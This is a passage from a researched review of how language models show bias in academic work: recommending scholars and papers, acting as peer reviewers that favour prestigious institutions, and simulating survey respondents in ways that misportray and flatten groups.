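The second result is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because a moderate skew could easily go undetected in lists of only 50 names. The benchmark was also imbalanced, so matching it meant that both lists consisted mostly of men. The paper's abstract states that the models tend to recommend more cited papers, which conflicts with its results, where the models' papers had fewer citations on average than the benchmark's. The researchers built the benchmark partly by sorting papers by citations, so it would be hard for any model to exceed its average.

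Details in a prompt can change which scholars an LLM lists. In a third study called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested 43 LLMs in six disciplines and varied details such as the location mentioned in the prompt. Prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists. Prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate lists, but these had little variety and favoured very productive scholars.

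### When prestige is fair evidence

Considering a paper's venue can be reasonable. A reader who asks for the most influential work on a topic wants highly cited papers, and Jinadu and colleagues say that following prestige would not be bias in that case. They count it as bias in their own test because the user asked for the paper that best addressed a question, and the models' answers did not mention that prestige had affected the choice.

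Their argument is strongest for relevance, because an abstract usually shows whether a paper addresses the question, and the name of the conference adds little. But an abstract rarely shows whether the methods were sound, so a tool that can't read the full paper may reasonably treat a selective venue as a clue to its quality.

A tool can still give too much weight to a clue such as the journal's name. Suppose 80% of the papers in a leading journal have sound methods, compared with 60% in a lesser one. A tool that always breaks ties in favour of the leading journal is using real evidence, but it never recommends the lesser journal's paper in a tie, even though most of that journal's papers are sound. With the full text, the tool could check the methods directly and would need the journal's name less.

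Citation counts are also weak evidence of a new paper's quality, because it has had little time to be cited. If search tools recommend highly cited papers and researchers then cite those recommendations, the count increasingly measures past recommendations instead of quality, much as crime records can come to measure where police patrol. Where scholars in developing countries already receive fewer citations for similar work, the count is also a proxy for the author's country.

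### What people have actually cited

The experiments above measure what models suggest, but not what authors then read and cite. The best evidence so far on that points the other way. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 246 million views and downloads of papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. Microsoft added an LLM to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The researchers compared how Bing users' reading changed afterwards with how Google users' reading changed over the same period, so that trends common to both would cancel out. Bing users opened books 26.3% more often, and they moved towards papers that were slightly newer and had fewer citations.

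The researchers also compared authors whose abstracts began to show signs of LLM writing with similar authors whose abstracts did not. After adopting LLMs, authors cited books 11.9% more often. The works they cited were about 0.4 years newer on average and had 2.3% less citation impact.

These results are compatible with the experiments, because Bing's LLM could search the web, whereas the models that strongly favoured famous papers relied on their training. Authors also choose which of an LLM's suggestions to use. The study could not establish that LLMs caused the changes, because early adopters may differ from other researchers, and abstracts are an imperfect guide to who used an LLM. Its data end in June 2024, before tools that search for papers and write whole literature reviews became common.

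Newer experiments suggest that both tendencies can coexist. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs write replacements for citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing. The models over-cited popular and older papers, but the authors they cited were further from the writers' networks of collaborators than those the writers had cited. That could help newcomers who lack well-connected colleagues, provided the newcomers' papers are well known enough for the model to suggest them. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the format, age and citation counts of cited works, not who wrote them, so their data don't show whether AI tools have widened or narrowed gaps by gender and country.

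## Do AI reviewers judge papers by their authors?

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it usually asks other researchers to comment on it, score it and recommend acceptance or rejection. Many of these reviewers now use LLMs. An AI search tool that favours prestigious papers affects who gets read and cited, but a reviewer with the same bias affects which papers get published. Several experiments have found that AI reviewers favour authors from well-known institutions. The bias is usually small, and much of the disagreement about it comes from differences in how researchers measured it.

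### AI in peer review by late 2026

Rules on AI in peer review vary widely, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. CVPR and ECCV, two computer vision conferences, banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2026. *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) allow AI help with wording. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, required reviewers to disclose how they used LLMs but did not forbid particular uses. AAAI, a general AI conference, added AI-written reviews to the human ones in 2026 and left the decisions to people. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is deploying an AI reviewer to check whether papers are sound. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley have tested AI for screening manuscripts, according to Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*.

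Reviewers often break these rules. ICML 2026, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 papers, assigned each reviewer in its main track to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. The survey relied on volunteers and excluded reviewers whom the organisers had caught, so the true rates may be higher.

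Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It classed 52% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% of reviews of other papers. Detectors often mistake a human review that an LLM has polished for an AI-written one, so these figures don't show how many reviewers let an LLM judge the paper. Sansing (2026) reports in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that PREreview, a smaller site for reviews of preprints, expects people to write every review but also sometimes finds what looks like undeclared AI use.

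ICML also moved some randomly chosen papers to its LLM ban. It accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of comparable papers under the looser policy, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the overall acceptance rate can stay the same while some authors gain and others lose, so the trial doesn't show whether LLMs favour certain authors.

### Human reviewers and famous names

Human reviewers, the natural comparison, are influenced by who wrote a paper. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins and colleagues studied a computer science conference at which some reviewers could see who had written each paper. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that seeing this information multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. Multiplying the odds by 1.58 would raise a 20% chance of such a recommendation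 to about 28%. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues also found that an author's prominence affects how reviewers judge a paper.

*Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that the bias varies in size and consistency between fields and methods. A 2021 study by Mathias Nielsen and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in reviews of abstracts.

### One paper, many universities

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) ran a paired audit of AI reviewers. They took 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and had nine models review the full text and score it from 1 to 10. Each prompt named one invented author, and they changed one detail about that author at a time. To test the effect of institutions, they used eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Cambridge, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the universities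 of Lagos and Rostock. Each institution appeared with a man's name and a woman's name, which gave 256 comparisons between stronger and weaker institutions for every paper.

The researchers measured the scores in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might print. The hard rating is the score it prints when it always picks the most probable output. The soft rating is the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

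soft rating = Σ r × P(r),

where P(r) is the probability of score r. Suppose that a model's probabilities for a paper are 60% for a 6 and 40% for a 7 when the author is at MIT, and 70% and 30% when the author is in Lagos. The hard rating is 6 both times, but the soft ratings are 6.4 and 6.3.

The table shows the results for accepted papers in four of the models. The columns headed "share" leave out ties.

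| Model | Hard: stronger / weaker / tied | Stronger's share | Soft: stronger / weaker / tied | Stronger's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 74% | 68.6% / 26.6% / 4.8% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% / 80.5% | 72% | 65.3% / 29.8% / 4.9% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% / 67.5% | 70% | 49.8% / 29.6% / 20.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% / 97.2% | 61% | 56.8% / 27.7% / 15.5% | 67% |

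Ministral's preference for stronger institutions seems about the same in its hard and soft ratings. When its hard ratings differed at all, the stronger institution won 74% of the time, and in the soft ratings it won 72%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude from the jump in Ministral's figures, from 4.3% to 68.6%, that the soft ratings reveal a much stronger hidden bias, but the preference shows in far more comparisons because ratings with two decimal places rarely tie. A gap of 0.01 counts as a win, just as a full point does.

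### Does a hidden difference matter?

If a reviewing tool always gives the most probable score, the author at MIT and the author in Lagos both get a 6, and the difference in the underlying probabilities harms neither of them. But chatbots usually pick at random among likely outputs, so the author at MIT would get a 7 in about 40 of every 100 reviews and the author in Lagos in about 30.

Printed scores vary this way in practice. In a second paper from the same group, *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had newer models review the same ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of each paper's scores was about half a point for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Soft differences can therefore affect authors on average, even when most single comparisons end in a tie. The effect depends on the size of those differences, which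 win rates don't measure.

Acceptance decisions are a better measure of the size of the bias. The researchers set an acceptance threshold and counted how often naming an institution changed the outcome, compared with naming nobody. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, naming a stronger institution turned 16.7% of rejections into acceptances, while naming a weaker one turned 10.3%. Most of these changes came from adding any author at all, or from chance, and prestige accounts for the remaining 6 or so points. Across the four models with reported figures, the equivalent differences ranged from about 2 to 7 points, which is a serious handicap for a paper near the threshold.

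The models may have been reacting partly to national origin, not just to prestige. Four of the eight weaker universities are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe or Vietnam, while none of the stronger ones is in Africa or Southeast Asia. The authors' names also matched the countries. One of Gemini's reviews listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might lack resources. Comparing Tsinghua with Henan University, or TU Munich with Rostock, would hold the country constant.

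Other signs of status also raised scores. Every model gave the higher score to authors with 100 publications at top venues much more often than to authors with none, and nearly all the models favored senior researchers over undergraduates. Gender had no consistent effect. On accepted papers with an MIT affiliation, Gemini gave men the higher score in 14.7% of comparisons and women in 12.5%, while GPT-4o mini gave women the higher score in 10.0% and men in 7.8%.

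### Half a percentage point

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer papers but repeated the test far more often. They took ten recent PNAS papers and had GPT-4o mini act as both editor and reviewer. Each paper appeared under 40 invented names, each paired with four American universities, two elite and two less prestigious. The model judged every combination 50 times at each of five stages, producing 400,500 outputs including a set of anonymous reviews.

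The paper reports that low prestige raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, or five more rejections per 1,000 reviews. The relative increase, about 7.5%, sounds larger because rejection was rare to begin with. Low prestige multiplied the odds of rejection by about 1.08, compared with the factor of 1.58 that Tomkins and colleagues found for top universities among human reviewers. The comparison is rough, since these ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal. Prestige might matter more for weaker papers, where the decision is closer.

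The model rejected 6.7% of anonymous papers, but only 5.0% on average when it saw an author's name and university. This difference is larger than the one due to prestige, so authors at less prestigious universities probably also benefited from being identified, though less than authors at elite ones. The anonymous rate is the least certain of these figures, because it rests on at most 500 outputs.

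Gender and race had effects close to zero overall. The prestige penalty appeared mainly in biology, where Howell and colleagues suggest that an institution's name is a better guide to its laboratories. They also had the model write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. The model gave authors at elite universities more publications and citations, and was far more likely to give them tenure, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. The CVs show that the model associates prestige with success, but they don't prove that this association caused the rejections.

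### Why some studies find no bias

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026), published in *JMIR AI*, by contrast found no statistically significant bias towards prestigious affiliations in any of the five open models it tested. The models sorted 200 published papers on organ transplantation into four groups according to the rank of the journal they belonged in. Each paper appeared in three versions, with no affiliation, a prestigious one or a less prestigious one. The models were also poor at the task, putting at most 35% of papers in the right group, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

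The study was too small to find an effect like the one in *Prestige over merit*, since half a percentage point of 200 papers is one paper. One model, Llama 3.3, put 48 papers in the top group when they had a prestigious affiliation and 41 when they had a less prestigious one, a gap of 3.5 points that was not statistically significant. The contrast in prestige may also have been weak. The researchers chose affiliations from a citation ranking with the US National Institutes of Health at the top and the Walter Reed Army Institute at the bottom, but Walter Reed is also well known in medicine.

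Low accuracy can also hide bias, because a model that puts almost every paper in the middle groups can't respond much to an affiliation or anything else. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found this pattern in two open models that reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8. The models, which read the text without figures, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. They also found only 12% of the errors that Alharbi had planted in some of the papers.

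Alharbi reports no effect of affiliation, but the numbers are close to those in *Prestige over merit*, which did report one. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, modest-sounding ones, and Pixtral Large gave 7.13 and 7.08. These gaps are 0.7% to 0.8% of the score. In *Prestige over merit*, low prestige cut the reviewer's quality score by about 0.6%. The scales differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but a gap of this size can be statistically significant in a very large sample and not in a smaller one.

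An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2024, von Wedel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 accept or reject 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations, and acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between affiliation tiers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* compares this with a difference of 12.5 points in earlier research on human reviewers.

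Newer models have since replaced nearly all those in these tests, and they may be no less biased. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) gave four models abstracts with invented CVs or the names of famous researchers attached. The scores shifted with the author, though less for the smaller models than for the larger ones. The researchers suggest that greater knowledge may make a model more prone to this bias. However, they used only abstracts, and author details may affect scores less when a model is given the whole paper.

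### Language as a clue to origin

A paper's English can suggest where its author comes from even when the name is hidden. In an experiment by Stephen Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), abstracts with the same scientific content received lower ratings from human reviewers when their English did not sound native.

LLMs can now fix an author's English, but reviewers may instead treat signs of AI use as clues to where the author is from. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) describes Haley Lepp and Daniel Scott Smith's study of nearly 80,000 reviews from a computer science conference. They found bias against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken, and it weakened only slightly after ChatGPT appeared. In interviews with 14 participants, they found that reviewers had begun to take words common in AI text, such as "delve",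 as a sign that the author came from a non-English-speaking country. The interviews are too few to show how common this is.

Signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated, because they can't tell whether the authors stand behind the claims. The pledge warns against rejecting a paper on evidence of AI text alone, and it applies regardless of nationality. But if authors who are less fluent in English rely on AI more, the pledge will affect them more.

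AI reviewers seem less sensitive to non-native English. *Style over Substance?* used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers. It also created a confident and a cautious version of each paper. The table shows how often each version got the higher score from three of the six models tested, and how often only one version passed the acceptance threshold.

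| Reviewer | Native / non-native scored higher | Confident / cautious scored higher | Accepted only if confident / only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |

None of the six models showed a significant preference for native style. When the researchers told three of them to give weight to style, a strong preference for native writing appeared, so the test was able to detect such a preference. However, the non-native versions were grammatical and fit to publish, and real papers with mistakes might do worse.

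Confident wording mattered much more, but the cautious versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. That many qualifications can make a finding seem weaker, so some loss of marks may be reasonable. The effect could still disadvantage authors whose language or training encourages caution, though the experiment did not test this.

Using AI to write a paper can help it with an AI reviewer but hurt it with a human one. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. The researchers then asked people to judge the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the AI-written paper. People preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. Because these pairs were extreme cases, AI and human reviewers probably disagree less in general.

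### When a model recognises the author

Many conferences remove authors' names before review, which should prevent biases that depend on names and institutions. But a model may still be able to identify who wrote a paper. Before their main experiment, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could correctly name who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers, although it had no internet access and the papers came out after its training data ended. The titles and authors' names for those six were already in the training data, often because the work had attracted media attention earlier. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone.

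Ten papers from a prominent journal can't show how often this happens elsewhere. LLMs are probably also better at recognizing highly cited researchers, since Kalhor and Mashhadi got better answers about them when they asked LLMs for lists of coauthors. Hiding names may therefore work for unknown authors but leave famous ones with whatever advantage their names bring. An AI reviewer with web access could also identify authors by searching for a paper's title and finding a preprint.

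The rest of the paper also contains clues to who wrote it, since authors tend to cite their own earlier work and acknowledgements often name a university or a funder. Alharbi deleted both the acknowledgements and the reference lists to keep the models from identifying the authors. A journal can easily leave out the acknowledgements, but a reviewer needs the references to judge whether the work is new.

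## Can language models stand in for human research participants?

Researchers can use LLMs to generate a study's data, as well as to find and review papers. Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers describe a person to a model, have it answer as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of people. The answers are called a silicon sample. If the model misrepresents a group, researchers may draw false conclusions about that group without having surveyed any of its members.

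### From a survey profile to a simulated vote

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made silicon samples with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote short descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters, using each person's race, sex, age, ideology, party and other details. They then added an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete it with each candidate's name.

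They used real profiles because the people who write online aren't a fair cross-section of voters. If V is a vote and B is a person's background, the share of people who vote a given way is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all backgrounds. The survey supplies P(B), a realistic mix of backgrounds, so the model only has to supply P(V | B), the chance that someone with a given background votes that way. If the model gets this chance wrong for some group, a realistic mix won't correct it.

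GPT-3 estimated Donald Trump's share of the vote at 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the ANES participants, and at 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. It matched between 85% and 89% of individual votes, depending on the election. But the descriptions of participants it was given included party and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. GPT-3 correctly predicted the votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of independents, for whom random guessing would have been right about half the time.

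### What an interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models simulate people more accurately when given more information about each person. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the paper's latest version, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a standard survey of American attitudes, without seeing those answers.

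| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on demographics alone did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews helped much more, but not on every task. In games played for real money, no version of the simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing the average. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) had interview-based simulations judge new product ideas. The simulations roughly matched the overall spread of opinions, but not the views of the particular people they were based on.

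Accuracy also varied between groups. Park and colleagues found a difference of 7.9 percentage points between the best and worst predicted ideological groups when the model was given only demographics. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this to 5.2 points. Those groups differed by the same amount in how consistently they answered when asked twice. But for race, using interviews alone widened the gap by 1.8 points.

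### Predicting experiments

Silicon samples do better at predicting the effects of experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each experimental condition, then compared the average answers. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the 469 real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended, whose results the model could not have memorized.

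One reason may be that an experiment measures the difference between conditions. If a model makes every simulated participant too generous by the same amount, the error cancels out.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is three times the true effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues tried, even their best simulations exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so someone who relied on such a prediction might recruit 100 people for a study that needs 2,400.

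### Why models misrepresent groups

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that these problems arise partly because LLMs learn from online text, which rarely states who wrote it. A blind person writing about football may never mention being blind, while an article that mentions blindness often may have a sighted author. A model told to answer as a blind person therefore draws heavily on what other people say about blind people, and Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal.

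They also argue that models flatten groups, giving less varied answers than real members would, because training rewards likely text. This step needs a qualification. Suppose 60% of a group would say yes to a question and 40% no. In pretraining, the usual penalty for a model that gives "yes" a probability of q is, on average,

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.6. This penalty favours the true split over the majority answer, so something else must contribute to flattening. Post-training is a likely candidate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can correctly describe a 70/30 split of opinion in a single answer, yet fail to reproduce it when it answers as one respondent at a time.

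Finally, an identity prompt treats a group as uniform. If the prompt specifies only that someone is a Black woman, it implies that this should determine her answer. GPT-4 opened some replies with "Hey girl!" when prompted to answer as a Black woman, and some with "Hey buddy" when prompted to answer as a White man.

Wang and colleagues tested the argument in 2023 with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them, then checked which set of answers the models' answers resembled more. They used six measures of similarity for each model, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity.

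When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of members in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The result for White people fits the theory, since other people may mention White people's race more often than White people do. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

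The six measures were all applied to the same answers, so 16 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be. The paper singles out only these three identities on this question, and it found no misportrayal in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. The evidence of flattening is broader, because the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group, model and measure. Flattening also appeared in a model whose developers had removed moralising examples from its training data, so safety training can't be the only cause.

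Two remedies helped somewhat. Using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of real members of the group. Making GPT-4's output more random added variety, but the model began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

### Exaggerated differences

Newer models have the same difficulties. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographics of real respondents to the GSS and to the World Values Survey (WVS), the latter from 63 countries. They compared the LLMs with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among other respondents with similar demographics. On the GSS, the best LLM and the table were both 58.9% accurate, while a simple statistical model reached 62.2%. On the WVS, the LLMs were 11 to 22 points less accurate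 than the table.

The models also made people's groups matter too much. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A researcher who relied on the models would report that trust in banks is sharply polarised politically.

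Flattening can raise η² even if the differences between groups stay the same. If the variation is 1 between groups and 9 within them, η² is 10%, but it rises to 50% if the variation within groups shrinks to 1. The simulated gaps between groups were also too large, however. In Sonnet's answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. On one WVS question, about whether governments or individuals should provide for people, answers differed between education levels by less than 5 points among real respondents and by 74 points in the simulation.

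In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found a similar problem with the correlations between opinions. Real people often agree with their party on one issue and not on another. In the simulations, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model tested. Unlike the others, it answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

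Adding randomness lowers these correlations but also makes each simulated person's answers unreliable. With one model, personas given the usual remedies were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people when asked the same questions twice. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting traits, such as low interest in politics or unusual views on one issue. This worked better, but the errors still exceeded the differences between two samples of real people.

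Not every study finds exaggerated group differences. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 LLMs' answers to questions about work with those of 263 Lithuanian employees. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and non-managers. Attitudes to work may be less tied to stereotypes than attitudes to politics.

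### Correct totals, unrealistic people

A silicon sample, a set of survey respondents simulated by a language model, can match the real totals for every question and still contain no realistic respondents. For example, a model could simulate six people whose answers about trusting the police, the courts and parliament match the totals from six real people on each question, even though none of the simulated people has a realistic combination of answers.

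| | Real answers (police, courts, parliament) | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no |
| Person 2 | yes, yes, no | yes, no, no |
| Person 3 | no, no, yes | no, yes, no |
| Person 4 | no, no, no | no, yes, no |
| Person 5 | no, no, no | no, no, yes |
| Person 6 | no, no, no | no, no, yes |

In both the real and simulated samples, each of the three institutions is trusted by two people, so a question-by-question comparison shows no error. But half of the real people trust none of the institutions, while everyone in the simulation trusts at least one.

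Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of this failure, the respondent coverage gap. In the example, let the distance between two people be the share of questions they answer differently. Person 1 differs from the closest simulated person on two questions, a distance of 2/3, and no real person is farther from the simulation than that. Among the real people themselves, nobody is more than 1/3 from their closest match. The gap is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. To keep a few unusual people from deciding the result, the actual measure uses the 95th percentile instead of the largest distance:

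coverage gap = d₉₅(real to simulated) / d₉₅(real to other real).

A value of 1 means that the simulation covers real people as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean that some people have no close match in the simulation.

The researchers used 100 questions from the American part of the WVS and 100 from the 2024 ANES. They generated 100 respondents for each of several hundred demographic groups and compared six LLMs with three statistical methods. The simplest method draws each answer separately from the real distribution for that question, ignoring how a person's answers relate to each other. A two-class model does the same within each of two types of respondent. A Gaussian copula draws all the answers together, so that answers to each pair of questions are correlated roughly as they are among people.

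| Source of the respondents | Coverage gap, WVS | Coverage gap, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.370 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.353 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.332 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.277 |
| Separate draws for each question | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Two-class model | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
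| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |

Every LLM did worse than all three statistical methods. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the LLMs' answers to match the real totals, the gaps fell to between 1.126 and 1.232, which was better than separate draws but still worse than the other two methods. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, had slightly smaller gaps than separate draws on the ANES, but no model in any setting matched the copula.

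The comparison favours the statistical methods because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. The Lithuanian study avoids this problem by fitting its copula only to other employees. On an overall score for reproducing the statistical properties of the human data, the copula got 0.82 and the best of the 37 LLMs got 0.81. The real answers of the people whose profiles the LLMs used scored 0.89.

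Unrealistic simulated respondents can lead to false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined indirect effects, such as a person's attitude to change affecting their performance by making them more engaged at work. The simulated answers produced statistically significant results for four of seven such effects where the human data showed none.

### The pull towards acceptable answers

People sometimes tell interviewers what sounds good instead of what they think, and LLMs show a similar bias. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) asked three models ten ANES questions on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance. Compared with real respondents, the models leaned towards the more socially approved answers.

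The researchers think post-training against prejudice is largely responsible. Such training makes sense for a chatbot, but a survey simulation needs to reproduce the prejudices that some respondents hold. The test can't fully separate this effect from a political lean, because whenever a question had a more approved answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one.

Two of the three models gave answers closer to the human ones when the prompt used more neutral wording and asked what "this respondent" would think. Most of the improvements varied too much across questions to show that the method would work on other questions. Encouraging the models to be sincere or analytical did not consistently help.

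Models can also err in the opposite direction. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared 193 people with five open models in a study of stereotypes about 50 groups, each combining several identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The differences between human and model ratings were 1.5 to 2 times the researchers' baseline for variation within the human ratings.

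People may hide their prejudices when they rate groups, which may explain some of this difference. Even so, the models' ratings would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what people report. Khan and colleagues also compared how closely the models matched people across groups. By their measure, the match was uneven enough to fall below a four-fifths threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status in all five models.

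### Uses that the evidence permits

Researchers can reasonably use a silicon sample to pilot a questionnaire, because real people will answer it afterwards. The sample can reveal unclear questions or missing answer options, and suggest relationships worth testing. Argyle and colleagues spent only $29 on GPT-3 for their first study. Researchers still need to check how the model reacts to wording and option order. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options on the GSS, about 10% of the two Claude models' answers changed, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was repeated.

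Silicon samples can also help researchers decide which of many possible experiments to run first. Ashokkumar and colleagues' work supports this use, but it doesn't support setting the number of participants from the predicted effects. Wang and colleagues accept simulations where taking part would expose people to distressing material. Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas can use random personas with details such as pets and favourite meals. Wang and colleagues found that these produced at least as much variety as personas based on race or gender, without attaching opinions to an identity.

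Whatever the use, researchers should commit to a model, prompt and settings before seeing the results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that these choices changed how well silicon samples matched human data. The configurations that most often did better than a second human sample used little or no demographic information, which undermines the idea that the method works because of the demographic profile.

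The evidence doesn't support using silicon samples to measure differences between groups, to study how opinions fit together, or to replace participants altogether. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* likewise treats LLMs as simulation tools whose output researchers must check against human data. (Having a model code answers that real people gave is a separate practice, with its own risks.)

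Language models are especially poorly suited to estimating a minority's views, although researchers may be tempted to use them because small groups are hard to recruit. A survey of 100 real members has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, while a simulation of 10,000 has one of about 1 point. But the smaller margin only reflects chance variation in the model's answers. If the model is wrong about the group by 20 points, simulating more people won't correct that error. Researchers have to survey real members of the group to measure it.

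## What happens to a study when a model labels its data unevenly?

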